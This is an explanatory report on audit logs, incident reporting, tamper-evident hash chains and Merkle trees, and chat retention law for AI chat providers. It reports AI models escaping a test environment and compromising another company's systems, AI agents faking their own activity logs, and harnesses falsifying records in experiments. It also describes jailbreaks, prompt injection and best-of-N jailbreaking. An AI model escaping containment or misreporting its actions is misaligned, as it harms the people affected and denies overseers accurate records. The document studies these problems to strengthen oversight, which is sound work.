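# Incident reporting and audit logging by AI chat providers as means of accountability

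## What are logs and incident reports supposed to achieve?

Companies that run AI chat systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude, use audit logs to record what those systems do and incident reports to tell others when something goes wrong. Most conversations with these systems happen in private, so when a reply does harm, often the only witness is the person who received it.

Lawmakers and companies rely on three instruments to hold AI chat providers accountable. An *audit log* is a time-ordered record of a system's events that a company keeps so that someone can later check what happened. A *report channel* is a form, address or portal through which users, researchers, employees or members of the public can raise a safety problem. A *duty to report incidents* is a legal requirement that a company inform an authority when its system has contributed to serious harm.

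Logs and incident reports are still needed when models are tested before release. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so authorities need a way to learn what happens once a model is in wide use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists cases of harm in which general-purpose systems have already played a part, including a $25.6 million financial scam and the planning of attacks with explosives.

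### Accountability as a relation

The goal of logs and incident reports is usually called accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) argues that the term is used too loosely and defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. Bovens was writing about public bodies, mainly European ones, but the definition also fits a company that runs a chat system and the authorities that can call on it to explain itself.

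Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability. A company that publishes a safety report every year informs the public, but nobody in particular is entitled to question the report or rule on it. Consequences must also be possible, even if no forum ever imposes them, because otherwise the company is only volunteering information. They can be fines, damages, bad publicity or a blocked decision, and they may come from a different body than the one that asked the questions. For example, an ombudsman may expose a failure and parliament may then apply the pressure.

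Two of the problems that Bovens describes apply well to chat systems. The first, "many eyes", is that an organisation answers to several forums at once, each with its own criteria. For example, a privacy regulator may fault a company for storing a conversation that a civil court later wants to read. The second, "many hands", is that so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Forums often deal with this by holding the whole organisation to account, but that works less well when the people involved work for several companies, as they often do with chat systems.

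Accountability in this sense examines past conduct, but part of its value is in improving future conduct. Bovens gives three reasons for wanting it: democratic control, a check on the abuse of power, and learning. On the third view, the prospect of sanctions pushes an organisation to look for better ways of working, and a public process teaches others in the same position what to avoid. The case for incident reporting rests largely on learning, but a company that expects to be punished for what it reports has a motive to report less.

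Under *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), those who develop, deploy or operate AI should also ensure traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, "to enable analysis of the AI system's outputs and responses to inquiry". Traceability means being able to work back from an output to the data, settings and choices behind it. An official can often reconstruct a decision from memory and minutes, but a chat company cannot explain a past conversation without a record of it, because the same question may get a different answer a minute later and a different model may be running by the following month.

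The OECD's accountability principle gives AI chat providers a good reason to keep logs but leaves open who may demand to read them. The OECD describes accountability as an ethical, moral or other expectation that guides conduct, and distinguishes it from liability, which concerns legal consequences. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call an actor to account. The OECD principle is closer to accountability as a virtue.

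### What each instrument contributes

Logs help with the first stage of the accountability relationship, in which the forum learns what happened. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen as saying that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as applying standards and sanctions. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, divides accountability into answerability and auditability. Logs help with auditability, but answerability still requires a person who can justify the decisions behind the system.

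A log records only what passes through the system. If someone follows a chatbot's medical advice the next morning and falls ill, the log will not show the illness, and the recorded conversation may look unremarkable. Report channels exist to collect information the company cannot see. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's template for incident reports. Anyone with knowledge of the event can submit a report, including users, affected people, the developer's employees, public-interest groups and government bodies. Seven of the template's 29 items are mandatory, including how the AI system relates to what happened.

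The information in logs and user reports may never leave the company. The *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025), from the Hong Kong government's Digital Policy Office, recommends that service providers make their systems traceable and auditable and set up feedback channels, and that users report unlawful or inaccurate output to the provider. Under such recommendations, a provider may keep excellent records and receive many reports but still decide whether anyone outside sees them. A legal duty to disclose them removes that choice and puts the facts before an outside forum.

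A case from 2026 shows how the first stages of accountability, in which a forum receives information and asks questions, go further than a press release. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) recount in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the events to the public and to the AI Office, the European regulator for such models. In their view, EU law made this incident reportable but may not cover the next one. By late November, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

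### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The most widely used definitions of AI incidents and hazards come from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which divides events by whether harm occurred. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, counts as a hazard.

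Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine. If the person takes it and falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist catches the error first, it is a near miss. If a researcher finds that the model tends to confuse two units of measurement, that is a hazard, even if nobody has asked it about a dose yet. A scheme that collects only incidents would record the problem only after someone had been harmed.

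Several of the clarifications that Perset and Aranda attach to the definitions matter more for chat systems than for most other software. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, "use" includes misuse, whether intentional or not, and small incidents can add up to a serious one. The word "indirectly" also matters, since text seldom injures anyone until a person acts on it.

Legal reporting duties start with more serious events. Perset and Aranda reserve *serious incident* for death, serious harm to health and comparable damage, and they let each jurisdiction set its own threshold. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires reports only of serious incidents. The Commission notes in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) that the Act does not define an ordinary incident. California's law SB 53 uses its own term, "critical safety incident".

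### Provider, deployer and developer

Suppose a bank offers customers a chatbot on its website. A *model developer* trained the underlying language model and sells access to it. A software company built a customer-service product on that model and licensed it to the bank. The software company is the *provider* of the chat system, and the model developer is the provider of the model. The bank is the *deployer* of the chat system, an organisation that uses a provider's system in its own work or product. If the bank had paid for access to a model and built the chatbot itself, it could be both provider and deployer.

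Asian rules may use these words differently. The Digital Policy Office uses "service provider" for an entity that turns generative AI into an application for customers, so the term could include the bank itself.

The division matters because each company typically sees a different part of an event. The bank knows the customer and receives the complaint. The software company knows what instructions the chatbot was given. The model developer knows how the model behaves across thousands of other products, but perhaps not that this request came from a bank's customer. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes how these companies should report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, the class on which the EU AI Act places its heaviest duties. The process begins only when somebody at the deployer, in this case the bank, recognises a serious incident. The deployer then informs the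 provider and the authorities, and the provider investigates and reports. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's obligations.

### From stated purposes to five questions

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives four aims for the duty to report such incidents: to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains that early detection lets authorities spot harmful patterns while there is still time, and that quick action means they can order corrections. Accountability means that providers, and to some extent users, take responsibility for how a system works, and trust is supposed to follow from visible oversight. The duty was to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed it, and it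 will not cover the many everyday chatbots that fall outside the high-risk class. The four aims still fairly describe what people want from incident reporting in general.

But these aims are hard to test as stated. Public trust, for example, may rise because oversight works or because nobody has heard about the failures. It is easier to ask what must happen to a single harmful event before any of the aims can be met.

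| Question | What a "yes" requires | Aim that suffers most from a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Was the event recorded? | A log that still exists when someone asks for it | Clear responsibility |
| Did anyone notice it? | An automatic flag, a complaint or a human reader | Early warning |
| Did anyone report it? | Someone who knows of the event tells a body outside the company | Early warning |
| Did anyone judge it? | That body asks questions and reaches a view | Clear responsibility |
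| Did anything change? | A correction that reaches every place where the fault exists | Timely correction |

Losses compound from one step to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five of the harmful events that reach each step get through it. About 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would then be reported, and only about 33% would get through all five steps and lead to a change. If the law required a report of every harmful event, the 51% would be the *capture rate*, the share of events that should have been reported and were. The weakest step also limits the overall result. A provider that stores every word but notices only one harmful conversation in ten can report at most a tenth of them.

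### One conversation, followed through

The following case is invented. A man who has missed three mortgage payments opens his bank's chatbot late at night and asks what happens to the debt if he dies. The chatbot correctly explains that his life insurance would pay it off. He asks whether the policy covers suicide, and the chatbot again answers correctly, but it does not mention a helpline or offer to connect him with a person. The next day he tries to kill himself, and he survives after weeks in hospital.

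A usable record depends on three companies. The bank has stored the conversation but not the version of the model that produced it. The software company has the version number and the instruction that told the chatbot to keep to financial topics, which may explain the missing helpline. The model developer deleted its copy when its retention period ended. An investigator who gets only the bank's file will see a polite and accurate exchange about insurance and may blame the model for something an instruction caused.

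The event may also go unnoticed. The software company's automatic classifier is designed to detect expressions of intent, but the man only asked about a policy. He is in no condition to complain. His daughter finds the conversation on his phone and goes to the bank's website, where she has to classify her message as "cards", "loans" or "other". She picks "other", and an employee reads the message as a dispute about arrears and closes it with an apology. Even if the log is flawless, neither company has recognised the event as an incident.

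Suppose instead that the employee understands the message and the bank informs the software company. Somebody then has to decide whether the law requires a report. If the chatbot does not count as high-risk, the EU duty described above does not apply, and the company may lawfully leave the incident unreported. If the duty does apply, the next question is whether a malfunction caused the harm. Under the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, and a likely or indirect link can be enough. No log can settle whether he would have done it anyway, and the company that has to judge this first also has the most to lose if the malfunction is found to be a cause.

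An authority that receives an incident report still needs staff to investigate it. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives the market surveillance authority seven days to take appropriate measures. It also bars the provider from altering the system, including its log files, in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, unless the provider informs the authorities first. These rules help an authority that has the staff to read a conversation log and the power to obtain missing information from a model developer abroad. An authority with neither can only file the report and count it. The family might then turn to a civil court, which applies different criteria and would need the same records months or years later.

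Even a clear judgement may change little. The software company could add a helpline message to this bank's chatbot and leave forty other banks with the old instruction. The model answered a question about suicide cover without taking into account why a man in debt might ask it, and its developer could go on supplying it to insurers and debt advisers who never hear of the case. The field for the action taken in the OECD's template is optional, and Perset and colleagues state that their framework gives no specific guidance on how to prevent or correct anything after an incident. Somebody has to put the man's two questions to the chatbot again some weeks later to check whether its answers have changed.

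## What does a chat system's audit log record, and can it be trusted?

In the hypothetical bank case, the stored conversation did not include the instruction that might explain the missing helpline. An investigator needs a record of the system's instructions and other circumstances of the conversation, as well as its text, and some reason to believe that nobody has since altered that record.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a milder example, in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards a product that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. To review the case, the bank has to establish which model version was live, which prompt template and generation settings were active, who approved the release and whether anyone pushed through an emergency change. In many companies, those facts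 are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

### The fields of one exchange

The table below lists what a useful record of one exchange (a prompt and its reply) would contain. *System instructions* are text that a provider or deployer places before the user's prompt and that the user usually can't see. *Tool calls* are steps in which a chat system does something other than write, such as search the web or open a file.

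| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time | When did the exchange happen, and what came before and after it? |
| Account | Whose exchange was it, and through which product? |
| Model version | Which model produced the reply, and is it still in use? |
| System instructions | What had the provider or deployer told the model to do or avoid? |
| Prompt | What did the user ask, and what did they attach? |
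| Output | What did the user actually see? |
| Tool calls | What did the system look up, open, send or change? |
| Classifier scores | Did an automatic check detect a danger, and how serious did it appear? |
| Reviewer decisions | Did a person examine the exchange, what did they decide and why? |

The model version and system instructions are easy to leave out of a log because neither appears on the user's screen. A company can change either overnight, so each record has to identify the versions in use at the time. If a filter replaced the model's reply with a standard message, the log should hold both texts.

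Microsoft documents the audit records of Copilot, its assistant for office files, email and meetings. Each record contains the user, the time, the application in which the exchange took place, and the model's name, version and publisher. A field called AccessedResources lists the files and emails that Copilot opened to produce its answer, and any that a policy blocked. Two flags mark suspected attacks: a *jailbreak*, in which the user tries to persuade the model to break its rules, and a *prompt injection*, in which a document contains hidden instructions for the model. Microsoft lists identifiers and flags for the messages but no text, so an auditor can learn who used Copilot and which files it read, but has to look elsewhere for what it answered.

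Adding fields to a log helps only up to a point. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual fields, such as inputs, outputs and timestamps, are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, careless delegation or oversight that nobody carried out, and these fields reveal little of this. A log may show that an employee clicked "approve" under a chatbot's draft, but not whether the employee read it.

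### Conversation logs, safety-decision logs and staff-access logs

It makes sense to keep separate logs because some people who need certain fields should not see the rest. A *conversation log* holds prompts, replies and tool calls. A *safety-decision log* holds classifier scores, flags, blocked replies and reviewers' decisions. A *staff-access log* records which employees opened a user's conversation, when, and why.

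The conversation log shows what the chatbot did, but the company's conduct is mostly recorded in the safety-decision log. Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies record when someone detected a problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided, such as withdrawing a model version or adding a filter. Companies would also record approvals and waivers there, with the responsible person's name and reasons. The staff-access log protects users against misuse of the other two logs, since someone will be tempted to read any large store of intimate conversations.

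Business customers can already obtain parts of this. The audit logs that Anthropic lets enterprise customers export show each chat only as an identifier, without its title or content. Customers can get the text through a separate export or through the Compliance API, an interface for oversight software. According to Anthropic, the API also supplies uploaded files and a feed of logins and administrative changes. One of the events Anthropic defines for customers indicates that an Anthropic employee opened the customer's data for a permitted reason.

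OpenAI has offered enterprise customers a similar service since December 2025. It provides what it calls "immutable, time-windowed" log files, with separate logs for administrators' actions, logins and use of its coding agent, Codex. Because OpenAI writes these files itself, customers who download them regularly are better protected than those who rely on its assurance that the files are immutable, since OpenAI cannot alter the customers' copies.

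### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, and the logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its operation. The article does not specify which fields a chat record must contain. Zhao (2026) adds in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, or who should write them.

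Article 12 doesn't cover most general chat systems, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not how capable its model is. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and Annex I lists laws on regulated products, such as medical devices. A general assistant isn't intended for any of these purposes. The bank's chatbot, which explains insurance policies, probably wouldn't be covered either, but a system that used the same model to score loan applicants would be. According to Zhao, systems with Annex III uses must comply from 2 December 2027, and Annex I products have until 2 August 2028.

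Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. According to Zhao, it moved to stage 50.20, ISO's code for the closing ballot, on 28 August, and it was still a final draft in September.

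The European timetable is tighter. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the version Europe's standards bodies plan to adopt, lists publication for June 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a separate European standard on logging, is due in May 2027. If both are published on time, companies will have about six months to implement them before the first high-risk duties apply.

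### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Even if a provider has logged every field in the table, a court that reads the log a year later still has to ask whether somebody changed it. Engineers cannot stop a company from editing files on its own computers, but they can make edits visible to others, a property called *tamper evidence*.

The basic tool is a *hash function*, written H below, which turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a whole library. Changing a single comma in the input gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same fingerprint.

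In a *hash chain*, each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the previous fingerprint, so that h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i), starting from a fixed value h_0. For example, a log might contain four entries: a user's prompt, a classifier's risk score of 0.91, the chatbot's reply, and a reviewer's decision to take no action.

```
h_1 = H(h_0, prompt)
h_2 = H(h_1, risk score 0.91)
h_3 = H(h_2, reply)
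h_4 = H(h_3, no action)
```

Now someone at the company changes the score to 0.19 to make the reviewer's decision look reasonable. Anyone who recomputes h_2 from the altered entry gets a value that differs from the stored one. The editor can replace h_2, but h_3 was computed from the old h_2 and no longer matches, and replacing h_3 causes the same problem for h_4. An editor with full control of the storage can replace all three values. The log is then consistent again, and an auditor who has only the log can't detect the change.

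The edit is detectable only if the company gave the original h_4 to an outsider, such as a regulator, a customer or a timestamping service, before the change. The new h_4 will not match the outsider's copy. The outsider needs only the 32-byte h_4 and never has to see a conversation.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small open-source library for hash-chained logs. It took about 22 microseconds to record an event on a single processor core, and checked a log of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. It detected all 2,000 of Nakrani's random alterations, which included edits, deletions, reorderings and forged insertions. The test did not include an adversary who recomputes the whole chain, and Nakrani acknowledges that only an outside reference would reveal such tampering. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that logs the permissions of AI agents, therefore gives operators the latest hash to save in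 storage that nobody can overwrite.

*aiAuthZ* lets operators honor users' right to have their conversations deleted while keeping permanent fingerprints. It chains a fingerprint of each entry's content instead of the stored text, so the chain still verifies after the operator erases the text, and the fact and outcome of each decision remain provable. Tamper evidence does not settle how long the operator should keep the text.

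### How a Merkle tree proves a single entry

A hash chain is awkward when an outsider wants to check only one conversation. To link entry 2 to the lodged h_4, the outsider also needs entries 3 and 4. In a busy chat service, there would be millions of later entries, and they would concern other people.

A *Merkle tree* solves this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, the company hashes each entry, then hashes the first two fingerprints together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into a single *root*, which it gives to an outsider. To prove later that the third entry is in the log, the company provides that entry, the fingerprint of the fourth, and the combined fingerprint of the first two. The outsider recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the one received earlier.

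Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A million entries is just under 2^20, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A court could receive a single conversation with those 640 bytes and confirm that it was in the log when the company lodged the root, without seeing anyone else's chats.

The method has long been used outside AI. *Right to History* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a public logging system that uses Merkle trees to protect billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. It also cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

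In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log for AI agents, which carry out tasks through long series of tool calls, and added protections one at a time. They tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because their design checks each entry against the one after it, and the last entry has none after it. Adding Merkle trees caught that edit too. Neither method caught a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows different ones to different people. Publishing the Merkle roots on a public blockchain exposed every fork.

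The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing one root for every 100 events was projected to cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At the lower rate, a billion events would cost about $23,000. Most of the measurements come from simulated workloads on one computer, and long conversations would take more storage, but a large company could hardly object to the cost. It also doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider an agreed timestamping service or transparency log simpler and cheaper where the parties already trust the same intermediary.

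### An unchanged log can still be incomplete

All of these methods protect *integrity*, meaning that the entries are the ones the system wrote. An investigator also needs *completeness*, an entry for every relevant event. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses their recorder produces no entry to hash.

Zhao proves that cryptography on the log itself cannot close this gap. In one scenario, an AI agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval, and logs both. In a second scenario, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any check that reads only the log must give the same result for both. The claim "a person approved every email" is true only in the first scenario, so such a check can never soundly confirm it. Signatures and lodged hashes don't help,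 because they cover only the entries that the agent submitted.

Disproving the claim is much easier, because a single genuine email without an approval is enough if the record of approvals is complete. A company's log can therefore be good evidence against the company even when it is weak evidence in its favour.

In 2025, a fault in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot left some file access out of Microsoft's audit log. Customers rely on this log to see who has opened which files, including files that Copilot reads on an employee's behalf. On 4 July, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on the log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had accessed the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he warns that the fault could arise by accident in ordinary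 use, and that a dishonest employee could exploit it to read files unnoticed.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft the same day. Copilot's behaviour had begun to change by 10 July, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives 17 August as the date of the fix. Microsoft classed the flaw as "important" but told Korman it would not assign the usual public identifier for security flaws, because the fix reached customers automatically. On a call on 14 August, it said it had no plans to disclose the flaw. heise online's *AI assistant* reported that Microsoft informed neither those affected nor the public. Korman later learned that another security researcher, Michael Bargury of Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

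The fix covered only later events, so a hospital that must be able to show who opened a patient's file would still have gaps in its log from before August. Without a notice from Microsoft, it had no reason to look for them. A hash chain would not have revealed the gaps, because every entry in the log was genuine and every link would have verified.

Korman explains that when Copilot opens a file for a user, the customer's audit log shows a Copilot interaction and no ordinary file access. He considers that design correct, because the user did not open the file directly. But if the Copilot entry fails to list the file, the log has no other entry that might reveal the omission.

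### Why the logged system should not write the log

Software faults can leave events out of a log by accident, and an AI system that can write to its own log may also leave them out on purpose. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that AI agents at OpenAI faked parts of their own activity logs in 2026. If the system being examined can write to the log, the log is only that system's account of itself, so another person or system should keep the record.

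Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much it helps to have a separate process keep a log. They studied the *harness*, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually also writes the log. In 28 test runs, they made a harness falsify its log as it wrote it, omitting the model's reply in half the runs and inventing a sentence in the other half. All 28 logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but a second log, kept by a separate process outside the harness, exposed the falsification in every run.

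Dai and colleagues then looked for such protection in 16 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Even without tampering, the released version of one popular harness omitted tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs, and the records contained no sign of the omissions.

Comparing a record line by line with a second log reveals alterations far more reliably than careful reading does. Dai and colleagues made one change to a copy of each of 115 records. The AI examiner that best distinguished altered copies from originals identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the line-by-line comparison found 64 of 66 alterations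 and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier round, it had flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exemptions, so the rules need fitting to each log format.

The second log has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, or 2.78 times as much in the researchers' storage format. It also has to cover more than the model's messages. When a harness wrote a false test result in the record and gave the model the same result, the log of messages contained the falsehood too. A separate log of the programs that had run exposed it in all 11 cases. These cases were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and nobody has published a comparable test on a public chat service.

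When a chat product involves several companies, a second company can already keep its own record of the exchanges, which can be compared with the first company's log. Dai and colleagues made this comparison for 708 model calls, and the model developer's copies matched their own log byte for byte. The comparison is possible only while both copies exist. In the bank case, the software company could not check its log this way because the model developer had deleted its copy.

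When one company runs both the model and the app, the user is the obvious second source of evidence, but the user's chat history is usually stored on the company's servers too. Korman could not provide a screenshot of the first time he saw the Copilot fault, because Copilot had apparently shortened the chat in his history. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that later work could run the recorder in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders that its code is the published version. That would make the log harder to bypass, though they do not expect it to guarantee that the log is complete.

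Zhao recommends naming who writes the second record before anyone makes a claim about the system. A checkable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to test it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. Suppose a chat provider says that a trained person reviews every conversation its classifier flags. To test that for March, an auditor would need the review policy in force, the flags recorded by the classifier's system, and the case files from the review team's separate system. If the first system shows 4,000 flags and the second shows 3,900 cases, the provider has 100 conversations to explain. If reviewers can delete flags before the count, matching figures would prove very little.

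## How long are conversations kept, and who can see them?

An auditor can compare a classifier's flags for March with the review team's case files only if the company still has both and must hand them over. For most chat systems, the provider decides how long it keeps conversations. The consumer retention periods in the table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The business periods apply to customers who use the models through an *API*, an interface for other companies' software. They come from OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

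| Provider | Ordinary chats | Deleted or temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Business use through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it, with no stated limit | Up to 30 days, or nothing for approved customers |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days after deletion | Flagged text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 30 days, or nothing by agreement, with exceptions for the strongest models |
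| Google | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours for temporary chats | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them | Separate terms for work accounts |

Microsoft's privacy FAQ for the consumer version of Copilot also gave a default of 18 months in 2025.

Harm can take much longer than 30 days to come to light. In the invented bank case, a 30-day limit could explain why the model developer no longer had its copy.

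Flagged conversations are kept longer. Anthropic keeps their text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Five years after an event, an investigator might learn that a classifier had rated a conversation as dangerous, but could no longer read it to judge whether the rating was right or the company should have acted.

Some copies of chats survive deletion but are of little use as evidence about one person. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps these copies for up to three years even if the user deletes the original. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them. These copies can help a company improve its model, but a family would struggle to find a particular conversation among them.

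### Business accounts with no retention

Under *zero data retention*, a provider stores neither the prompt nor the reply once it has answered. Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for this because they have promised their clients confidentiality. Even under such an agreement, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. Anthropic may also keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

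In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A classifier that checks each request and keeps no record of it may miss the pattern. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that Anthropic expected the policy to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

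OpenAI chose a different approach, which Axios reported in August in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps conversations either on computers the customer controls or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. The system automatically checks for patterns across related conversations. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, but its staff cannot read the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

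Anthropic has since moved towards a similar design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced that businesses would be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and have their employees review the alerts. Until this option is ready, eligible businesses can get temporary zero retention for some of the strongest models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

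Both designs protect confidentiality better than storage with the provider does, and they still allow some detection of misuse. But they leave the evidence with the deployer. A regulator that asks OpenAI about a harmful exchange at a bank might get a category and a severity level, and would have to ask the bank for the text of the conversation. If the bank's own chatbot caused the harm, the bank would hold the main evidence against itself.

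### A minimum and a maximum in European law

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can set a different period. Like the Act's logging duty, these minimums do not yet apply and will not cover most general chatbots.

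By contrast, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. It sets no fixed time limit, but a provider that stores chats for two years to investigate abuse must be able to show why two months would not be enough. Chats also often contain details about health, religion or sexuality, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

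The GDPR and the AI Act conflict less than they seem to. Under the GDPR, a legal duty to keep a log is a valid reason to process personal data, and people cannot demand erasure of data that a company must keep under EU law or needs for a legal claim. The AI Act also requires a record of events, but not necessarily the full text of every exchange. A company could keep the time, model version, flags and reviewers' decisions for years and delete most conversations much sooner, but it would then lose the evidence needed to check those decisions.

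The AI Act's six-month duty to keep logs does not cover ordinary chatbots, so their providers need another legal basis for keeping conversation logs. Google relies partly on its "legitimate interests", which include detecting abuse and protecting the public. Users can object to processing on this basis. Providers can avoid such disputes by deleting logs sooner, which the AI Act does not prohibit.

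### The New York Times case

A copyright dispute has tested these policies more than any safety case has. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was still deleting conversations under its usual rules.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT's output logs and to store separately those it would normally have erased. The publishers suing OpenAI quote the order in a later motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The order covered deleted and temporary chats on consumer accounts, as well as ordinary API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or customers with zero retention.

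OpenAI objected in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order was far too broad, made the company break its promise to delete chats within 30 days, and was based on speculation that the publishers might find something useful. Many users were also angry. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* quoted a post, viewed more than a million times, whose writer was appalled that a judge might investigate deleted chats.

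District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. That is a fair reading of the policies in the table, nearly all of which contain such an exception. But few people who delete a chat expect it to be kept because of a lawsuit between two companies.

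OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company still held some user data from April to September, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

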